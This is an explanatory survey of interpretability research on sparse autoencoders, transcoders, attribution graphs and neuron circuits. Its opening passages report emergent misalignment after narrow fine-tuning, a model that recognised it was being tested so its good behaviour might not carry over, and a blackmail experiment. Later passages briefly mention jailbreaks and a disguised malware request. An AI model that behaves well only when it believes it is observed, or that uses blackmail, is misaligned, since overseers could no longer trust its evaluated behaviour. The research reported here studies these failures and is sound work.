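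OpenAI used an SAE to explain a known failure, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained a TopK SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token. They used 136 billion tokens, over three times as many as for GPT-4's SAE, which had about eight times as many features. They applied the SAE to conversations and compared how active the features were before and after fine-tuning.

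One of the features that became more active corresponded to a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent. These interventions support the explanation much more strongly than a difference in activity alone would. But graders had already found the models to be misaligned from their answers, before anyone analyzed the features. The SAE was also trained on a base model, so it could have missed a concept that emerged only in fine-tuning.

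Anthropic used features in its release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the system card, a report on safety tests that accompanies a new model, the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. The researchers compared feature activity at different stages of training and found that features related to fake or suspicious content had grown stronger on the test scenarios. When they suppressed such representations, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. Gurnee and colleagues' later blackmail experiment on the same model is consistent with this result.

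The features gave Anthropic a reason to trust its behavioural results less, which is useful when deciding whether to release a model. They did not replace those results, and the assessment also relied on simulated conversations and the model's written reasoning. Anthropic could tell whether the suspicion mattered only by suppressing the features and observing how the model behaved.

Examples of SAEs in live systems are much rarer. The interpretability company Goodfire reported in 2025 that Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, was using classifiers built on SAE features to detect personal information in messages to its AI agents. Google's probes for monitoring Gemini serve a similar purpose without using an SAE.

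## Linking features into attribution graphs, 2024–2026

When a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a sparse autoencoder may show active features for Texas, Dallas and Austin. The model may have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it may have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together, with the Texas feature active only as a side effect. The list of features fits both explanations, so researchers need to know which features activate which others to tell them apart.

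### Circuits made of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features instead of whole attention heads. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term for whatever the SAE misses. This sum is exact, so they could treat features and errors as parts of the model without changing its output. They estimated the indirect effect of each part with integrated gradients, kept the parts whose effects were above a threshold, and selected the connections in a similar way.

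On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 parts recovered most of the model's performance, while recovering half of it with neurons took about 1,500. This comparison favours the features because the parts include error terms, each of which is a whole vector and can hold far more information than one neuron. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged the circuits. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand had 86 parts, few enough to read, but it recovered only 21% of the performance.

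They also put a circuit to practical use. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed by detecting gender. Its circuit had 67 features. After reading texts that activated each one, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women, and set these to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in both professions:

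| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

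A classifier that ignores gender should have predictions that match gender 50% of the time. The edited classifier came close, although the editing used no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses. This result would be hard to get if the features had been mislabelled, since removing the wrong ones would have left the gender cue in place or destroyed the profession cue. However, it only covers the classifier's predictions, and information about gender may well remain in the activations, as it did in debiased word vectors.

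### From autoencoders to transcoders

MLPs are the main obstacle to linking SAE features. A typical feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so an earlier feature's effect on a later one depends on what else is active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. Patching on that prompt cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always activate it.

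A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's, but it takes in the MLP's input *x* and learns to produce the MLP's output instead of rebuilding *x*:

loss = ‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output and *z* lists its feature activations.

The direct contribution of feature *i* to a feature *j* in a later layer, at the same token, is then

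*z*<sub>i</sub> (*d*<sub>i</sub> · *e*<sub>j</sub>)

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the decoder direction of the first feature and *e*<sub>j</sub> the encoder direction of the second. Only *z*<sub>i</sub> depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, a feature with an activation of 4 contributes 2, and the factor of 0.5 is the same for every text.

Because the dot products come from the weights alone, Dunefsky and colleagues could try to identify features in GPT-2 small without reading the texts that activated them. One feature received input from earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it detects semicolons in academic citations, then looked at the texts that activated it most strongly, which confirmed the guess. Guessing first removes the temptation to accept only circuits that fit a known answer.

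Changing the training target seems to do little harm. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also damaged predictions no more than SAEs at the same sparsity, but the researchers had tuned the learning rate for the transcoders.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic with the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

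*ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> *W*<sub>k→ℓ</sub> *a*<sub>k</sub>

Here *a*<sub>k</sub> lists the activations of the features in layer *k*, and *ŷ*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the reconstructed MLP output of layer ℓ. The three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Input | Target | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | The same activation | Squared error + sparsity penalty |
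| Transcoder | One MLP's input | The same MLP's output | Squared error + sparsity penalty |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | Every MLP's output | Both terms, summed over layers |

In the cross-layer version, the penalty for a feature is proportional to tanh(*c*‖*W*<sub>i</sub>‖*a*<sub>i</sub>), where *W*<sub>i</sub> contains all the feature's decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is hardly larger for a very active feature than for a moderately active one, so it shrinks strong activations less than an L1 penalty would.

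Models often repeat or strengthen the same information in layer after layer. When a model completed an analogy about capitals with "Denmark", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features for Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders replaced this chain with features in the first layer. Such replacements make graphs much easier to read but may hide real steps. In the same example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph could not show.

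### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. **Replace the MLPs.** Put the cross-layer transcoder's features in place of the model's neurons. The result is called the replacement model.
2. **Freeze the attention.** Run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and the scale factors of its normalisation steps, and hold both fixed.
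3. **Add error nodes.** At each layer and token, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. The output now matches the original exactly on this prompt.
4. **Compute the edges.** With everything else fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation times a constant weight, which includes the paths through frozen attention heads.
5. **Prune.** Keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, through any number of steps.
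6. **Group and test.** Combine similar features by hand into "supernodes", then change them in the original model and compare the effects with the graph.

Suppose that a feature which promotes the word "Austin" has these inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Activation × weight | Edge | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Texas" | 5 × 0.4 | 2.0 | 50% |
| "Say a capital" | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
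| "Dallas" | 2 × 0.2 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Error node | | 0.4 | 10% |

The edges add up to 4.0, which is the feature's value before its threshold. If "Dallas" also supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", its total influence is 0.50, with 0.10 direct and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 through "Texas". Pruning by total influence therefore keeps "Dallas" despite its small direct edge. According to the graph, multiplying "Texas" by −1 should change its edge to −2.0 and the sum to 0, which would switch off the "Austin" feature.

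Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The cross-layer transcoder for this model had 30 million features. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

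In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate others that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The two accounts from the start of this section are compatible because there is a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set groups of features in Haiku itself to negative multiples of their normal values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital. They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and collected the "California" features. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the original prompt with these, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

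The drop in "Texas" may be weak evidence about Haiku. The method holds the MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, so within those layers a feature's direct effects automatically agree with the graph. "Sacramento" is much better evidence, because the graph could have been wrong about everything between the swap and the output. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. But the test covers one question with a few substitutes, and regions other than American states needed stronger interventions. Anthropic's later swaps along J-lens vectors tested the same kind of reasoning on 50 questions.

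### Rhymes, sums and opposites

The best-known case study concerns rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of that line, and suppressing them led to wording that suited "habit".

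Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, a similar intervention worked only at the line break. These results support the claim that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks the features.

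For 36 + 59, the graph has parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another combines a final 6 with a final 9 to get a final 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying a one. A model that adds this way doesn't need a separate variable for the carry, which may be relevant to the failed search for a carry variable in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

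The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in unexpected places, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal began, volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Tests on the original sum gave less consistent results. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 gave 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9, but inhibiting those for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

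A third group of prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language, though the substitution needed six times the features' normal activation. They conclude that Haiku uses concepts common to several languages but defaults to English for output. This is a middle position in the debate over English readings in the logit lens.

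### Where the graphs fail

These examples were selected because the method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The replacement model also only approximates the original. With 10 million features, it chose the same next token as Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Error nodes make the replacement's output match the original's on any single prompt, but nobody can interpret them. For a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could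 not trace why Haiku refused.

Even when the error-corrected copy exactly matches the original model, it may not use the same mechanism. Researchers tested this by changing activations in both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but long chains of features need to be tested separately.

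Grouping features by hand is subjective but hard to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, a case of feature splitting. Graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To find this mechanism, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

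The largest gap in attribution graphs is that they cannot explain why an attention head attends to one token instead of another. They include the information that heads move between tokens, but the attention weights are frozen. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is how an induction head finds the name. Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression from earlier methods. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but left out how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct.

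They proposed to extend the graphs by splitting up the attention scores, the dot products of queries and keys. If the residual stream at each position is roughly a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of them:

score ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub> (*W*<sub>Q</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub>) · (*W*<sub>K</sub>*d*<sub>j</sub>)

where *i* runs over the features at the token that attends and *j* over those at the token it attends to. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large term should pair "current word is Aunt" with "previous word was Aunt". With about 100 active features per token, however, each head has 10,000 such terms for every pair of tokens. The behaviour may also be spread over several heads, in which case no single head's terms would explain it. Ameisen and colleagues suggested learning sparse replacements for whole attention layers to make the terms easier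 to interpret.

### Open tools

As with Claude 3 Sonnet, outsiders cannot repeat the Haiku experiments. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for models with public weights. Participants in the company's fellowship programme developed it with the research group Decode. The library computes attribution graphs from existing transcoders, displays them for annotation, and lets users test a graph by setting features to chosen values.

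Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind then jointly published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. This broadened the evidence beyond one company's private models, but it was not a fully independent check because Anthropic took part.

Training the transcoders is the most compute-intensive step. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, on one H100 AI processor, training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features, and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million. They note that single-layer transcoders or even plain neurons can serve as the nodes of a graph instead. In their comparison, graphs built from neurons were harder to interpret, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since made a new case for using neurons.

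## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods, 2024–2026

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes far more computation to train than a probe or a steering vector, so it should be able to do something those simpler methods cannot. Researchers can't check an SAE directly against the concepts a language model really uses, because nobody has a list of them. From 2024, several teams instead tested SAEs on practical tasks, such as recognising harmful requests or making a model mention baseball, and compared them with simpler methods.

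### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which had released Gemma Scope the year before, reported on a task where they had expected SAEs to do well. A probe that uses every dimension of an activation can learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as punctuation, and then fail on prompts without them. The researchers reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

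The researchers trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to separate harmful from harmless requests, using 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text added to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless ones only looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a harmful sentence. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the training prompts lacked.

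The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. Probes on about 20 features fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

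Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's AUROC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They suggest several other causes but could not decide between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack the features it needs. Accidental patterns may also have features of their own, in which case making a probe sparse would not keep it from using them.

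The SAEs did help to clean the data. In an early version of the dataset, one of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the comparison. This presumably helped the linear probe too, so the scores somewhat understate the SAEs' contribution.

Afterwards, the team put less work into SAEs and turned to other topics, including models that researchers deliberately train to deceive. Smith and colleagues write that their probing results alone would not have justified the change. They also considered negative results from other groups, and argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for investigating puzzling failures.

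### A test on 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad fit for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on Gemma 2 9B's original activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

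Kantamneni and colleagues considered a practitioner who picks one method per task using validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved test scores. This avoids the bias from trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score, which would favour SAEs by luck alone. With plenty of training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option would have slightly lowered the average test score.

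They then made the tasks harder, since a good set of concepts should help most when data are poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks whose test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language, plain logistic regression often did better than SAE probes.

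Readable features made some errors easier to fix. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, one of which had a label about scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on changed prompts by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another, but a third task seemed to need all eight.

A team at Anthropic had found that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting misuse of biology when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens. In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe this as part of a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

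Other results favor SAEs. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE classifiers beat a baseline on Gemma models, but that baseline used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline may not fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because the studies also differed in how features were selected and classifiers trained.

### Steering with AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering as well as detection, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts per layer came from the labels of Gemma Scope SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. A language model wrote example texts for each concept. The detection test included deliberately confusing texts that used a related word in a different sense.

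In the steering test, the model answers an ordinary instruction while a method pushes it towards a concept. A second language model then gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and writing fluently (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept has an arithmetic mean score of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. Steering the model so strongly that its text becomes incoherent also results in a score of 0.

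The simplest competitor that works on activations is the difference in means. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector was the same idea with one word on each side. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for detection and steering together. These are the averages across the four layers:

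| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
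| Counting words | 0.914 | Not possible |

Prompting beat SAE steering on 94.5% of concepts, while the difference in means beat it on only 58.7%. The difference in means also steered poorly, scoring 0.239, so most of the table's poor steering results reflect a problem with fixed directions in general. SAE features steered better than the linear probe even though the probe was far better at detection, so a direction that separates texts well evidently does not always change the output well.

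Much of the SAEs' weakness at detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues chose features using labelled examples instead, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often had a feature that detected the concept well but was labelled as something else. But the main attraction of SAEs is that they don't need labelled examples, and counting words did about as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe single tokens rather than broader ideas, which explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. On the MIB benchmark, which does not rely on such labels, SAE features were still no better than ordinary dimensions at isolating a variable.

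### Choosing better features to steer with

Researchers usually label a feature based on the texts that activate it, but the label may not match the feature's effect on the model's output. For example, a feature may respond to the word "Paris" but promote words about travel. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, therefore scored features by their effect on the output. Dropping features with low scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective, bringing it close to methods trained on labelled data.

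Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied to AxBench by changing where the labels come from. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their own posts, for instance with "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen matched each tag to the SAE feature whose activity best predicted it, ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, filtered by the output score, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They tuned the method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and held out layer 17 as a check.

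With the labels from several forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score. Prompting still scored higher and also improved, possibly because the tags were easier for the model to understand. On the concept score alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed. The output score mattered little, because features chosen only for matching a tag already steered well. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, since a feature that correlates with a topic need not cause the model to write about it.

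This is good evidence that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench suggested, but weaker evidence that SAE features do so in general. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE scores come from features picked because they matched a popular topic. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their usual labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's low scores. Their reply also depends on labelled data, as the difference-in-means method does. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for use in a product.

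A later benchmark, CLaS-Bench (2026), tested whether methods could make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report average scores over 32 languages, on a scale of 0 to 100, of 84.5 for the difference in means on the original activations, 42.3 for the difference in means on SAE features, and 67.7 for an English prompt. So prompting is not always the best way to control a model, but the simple direction again did better than the SAE. SAEs were available for only five layers, which may account for some of the difference.

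### Absorption

A poor score may mean the task was unsuitable. Other experiments test whether SAE features represent what they appear to represent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested features for the first letter of a word, because every token's spelling gives a correct answer to check against. For example, a feature for "starts with L" might fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature has absorbed the first-letter information.

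The sparsity penalty is lower when an SAE folds the "starts with L" direction into its "lion" feature. Suppose that the "starts with L" and "lion" directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and that the activation at "lion" is their sum. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both at strength 1 to reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. If the "lion" feature instead points along the sum, it can reconstruct the activation perfectly by itself, at a strength of √2. The penalty is then about 1.41λ, provided that the "starts with L" feature is off for this word.

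To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate it from feature splitting. They trained probes on one feature, then two, and so on. For the letter L, accuracy jumped when the probe got a second feature, which means that two features shared the letter, while for N one feature was enough. They then measured how often some other feature had absorbed the letter. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, which was a problem because developers had been aiming for both.

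Because of absorption, an inactive feature doesn't mean that its concept is absent. Active features may still be accurate, though, and the problem looks at least partly fixable. Smith and colleagues, though otherwise pessimistic, thought Matryoshka SAEs had made substantial progress on it.

### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. TopK SAEs varied more across starting weights than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

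Many dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well. One run may split features for dogs by breed and another by whether the dog is a pet or a working animal, and the loss may hardly distinguish them. The dictionary may also be too small for everything in the model, so that each run ends up with a different selection. If every run drew at random from one fixed set of real concepts, an overlap of 30% would imply a set about 3.3 times the size of the dictionary. (Training does not draw at random. Common concepts are more likely to turn up in every run, so the real set could be much larger.)

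The result means that no single dictionary can be treated as the list of the model's concepts, which counts against enumerative safety. It does not show that features found in only one run are false. Bricken and colleagues found their Arabic-script feature again in a second model, but they had chosen it for its clarity, and it may be more stable than most. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a feature can recur and still have the wrong label.

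### Features in a random network

The third result is harder to reconcile with the usual evidence for SAEs. Heap and colleagues (2025), mentioned earlier, found that SAE features from trained and random transformers were about equally interpretable by automated scoring.

The features of a random network can still reflect the text. A random layer transforms its input in a fixed way, so the word "dog" produces similar activations each time, and these differ from the activations for "treaty". An SAE can give "dog" its own direction, and a language model given the activating texts will correctly label it "the word dog". The same may happen in a trained model, where many features with high scores also stand for single words.

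A high interpretability score alone is therefore not evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, much as experiments with random labels showed that high probe accuracy could come from memorisation. Evidence from interventions still holds, because adding a feature's direction to a trained model can make it write about the feature's topic, while a random network produces gibberish regardless.

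The average score can also be high when the features active on a typical token make no sense. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features represent particular pairs of words, while a small remainder does nearly all the reconstruction. The word-pair features are rarely active but easy to label, so they raise the average. The researchers recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

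Tests on synthetic data, where researchers know the true directions, have given mixed results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that three of four recent designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Evidently, directions that blend several true ones can still reconstruct the data fairly well. The synthetic tests described earlier went much better, so the results depend heavily on how the data are made. None of these tests measures the recovery rate in a real language model.

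### The case for discovery

All the comparisons of detection and steering above use concepts that someone had already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that this is the wrong test. Researchers can use a probe only to confirm what they already suspect, as Yun and colleagues objected in 2021, whereas they can search an SAE's features for concepts they didn't expect.

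The question-mark feature fits this description, since nobody at DeepMind had thought to test for questions. The faults described above also matter less for discovery. If a feature suggests that two datasets differ in punctuation, a researcher can check by reading them, whether or not another random seed would have produced the same feature. However, finding some problems this way doesn't assure researchers that there are no others.

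Claims that SAEs are useful for discovery also need to be tested against simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using an SAE, for example by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring passages. That method needs two labelled groups to compare, and an investigator who only suspects that something is wrong with a model may have none. SAEs helped in audits of that kind, but those audits did not measure how well the same investigators would have done without SAEs. The argument that SAEs are useful for discovery is therefore plausible, and it explains where they have succeeded and failed, but it has far less controlled evidence behind it than the negative results on known concepts.

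### Which claims have support

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues assess particular claims about SAEs instead of giving a single verdict:

| Claim | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Feature circuits explain grammatical agreement | Controlled interventions support it for the sentences tested |
| A label identifies one feature | Labels can predict activations on new text, but the same label may fit unrelated features |
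| SAEs improve classification | Results depend on the classifier, the choice of features and the baseline |
| SAEs can safely remove dangerous knowledge | Studies use different questions and tests, and no general advantage has emerged |
| Some features represent abstract reasoning | Activation patterns alone cannot show this, and some of these features may respond to particular phrases |

The survey also shows how much a result can depend on details that a headline figure leaves out. In one study, strengthening a circuit of SAE features raised Gemma 2 2B's F1 score for classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 45.3 to 82.5. With a differently worded prompt, the score started at 86.4 and rose only to 89.4. An early test of removing biological knowledge from Gemma 2B used only the 172 of 1,273 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options.

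Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for a known concept. For controlling a model, they recommend trying a direction taken directly from the activations before training an SAE. They find SAEs more compelling when researchers can reuse one set of features across many questions, or want to find something they did not know to look for.

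## Reading neurons again and describing activations in sentences, 2025–2026

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. But neurons are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary, and they leave no reconstruction error. After the disappointing SAE results of 2025, some researchers checked whether the field had given up on neurons too early. Others kept the idea of an autoencoder but replaced its dictionary with sentences.

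### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than SAE features to account for subject–verb agreement. In January 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons had used the wrong values for the neurons.

Earlier work had treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as neurons. Unlike the activations of the neurons themselves, these entries have no special meaning individually, and neither do the coordinates of the residual stream. On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from output entries.

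The researchers also switched from integrated gradients to a method called RelP to estimate each neuron's effect. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes in their setup and can be noisy in deep models. RelP needs only one, because it treats part of each nonlinear step as a constant. Llama's neurons, for example, use the function SiLU(*x*) = *x* · σ(*x*), which equals 1.76 at *x* = 2. The slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the slope gives 2.18, which is too high. RelP holds σ(2) = 0.88 fixed and gets 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. Where two signals are multiplied together, RelP gives each half the credit, so the shares add up to the product.

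The researchers selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per task, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs in the unmodified model. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of that preference. The neuron circuits matched circuits built from SAE features of the MLP outputs, even though the SAE circuits could include error terms.

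A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because someone has to work out what each of the 200 neurons does. Agreement in template sentences is also an easy case. The researchers therefore repeated the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, this time in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. Cross-layer transcoders had given a similar result for Haiku but took much more compute to train.

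### The 2026 dispute over superposition

Nick Cammarata helped write the 2020 article *Zoom In*, which described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, while at Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that rejected superposition, the usual explanation of such neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store unrelated concepts together because they lack room to keep them separate. Cammarata argued that the evidence for it had been misread.

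He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Almost any two things have something in common, so this label means little unless it also predicts how the neuron responds to other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. That makes the label more convincing than one that only fits cats and cars.

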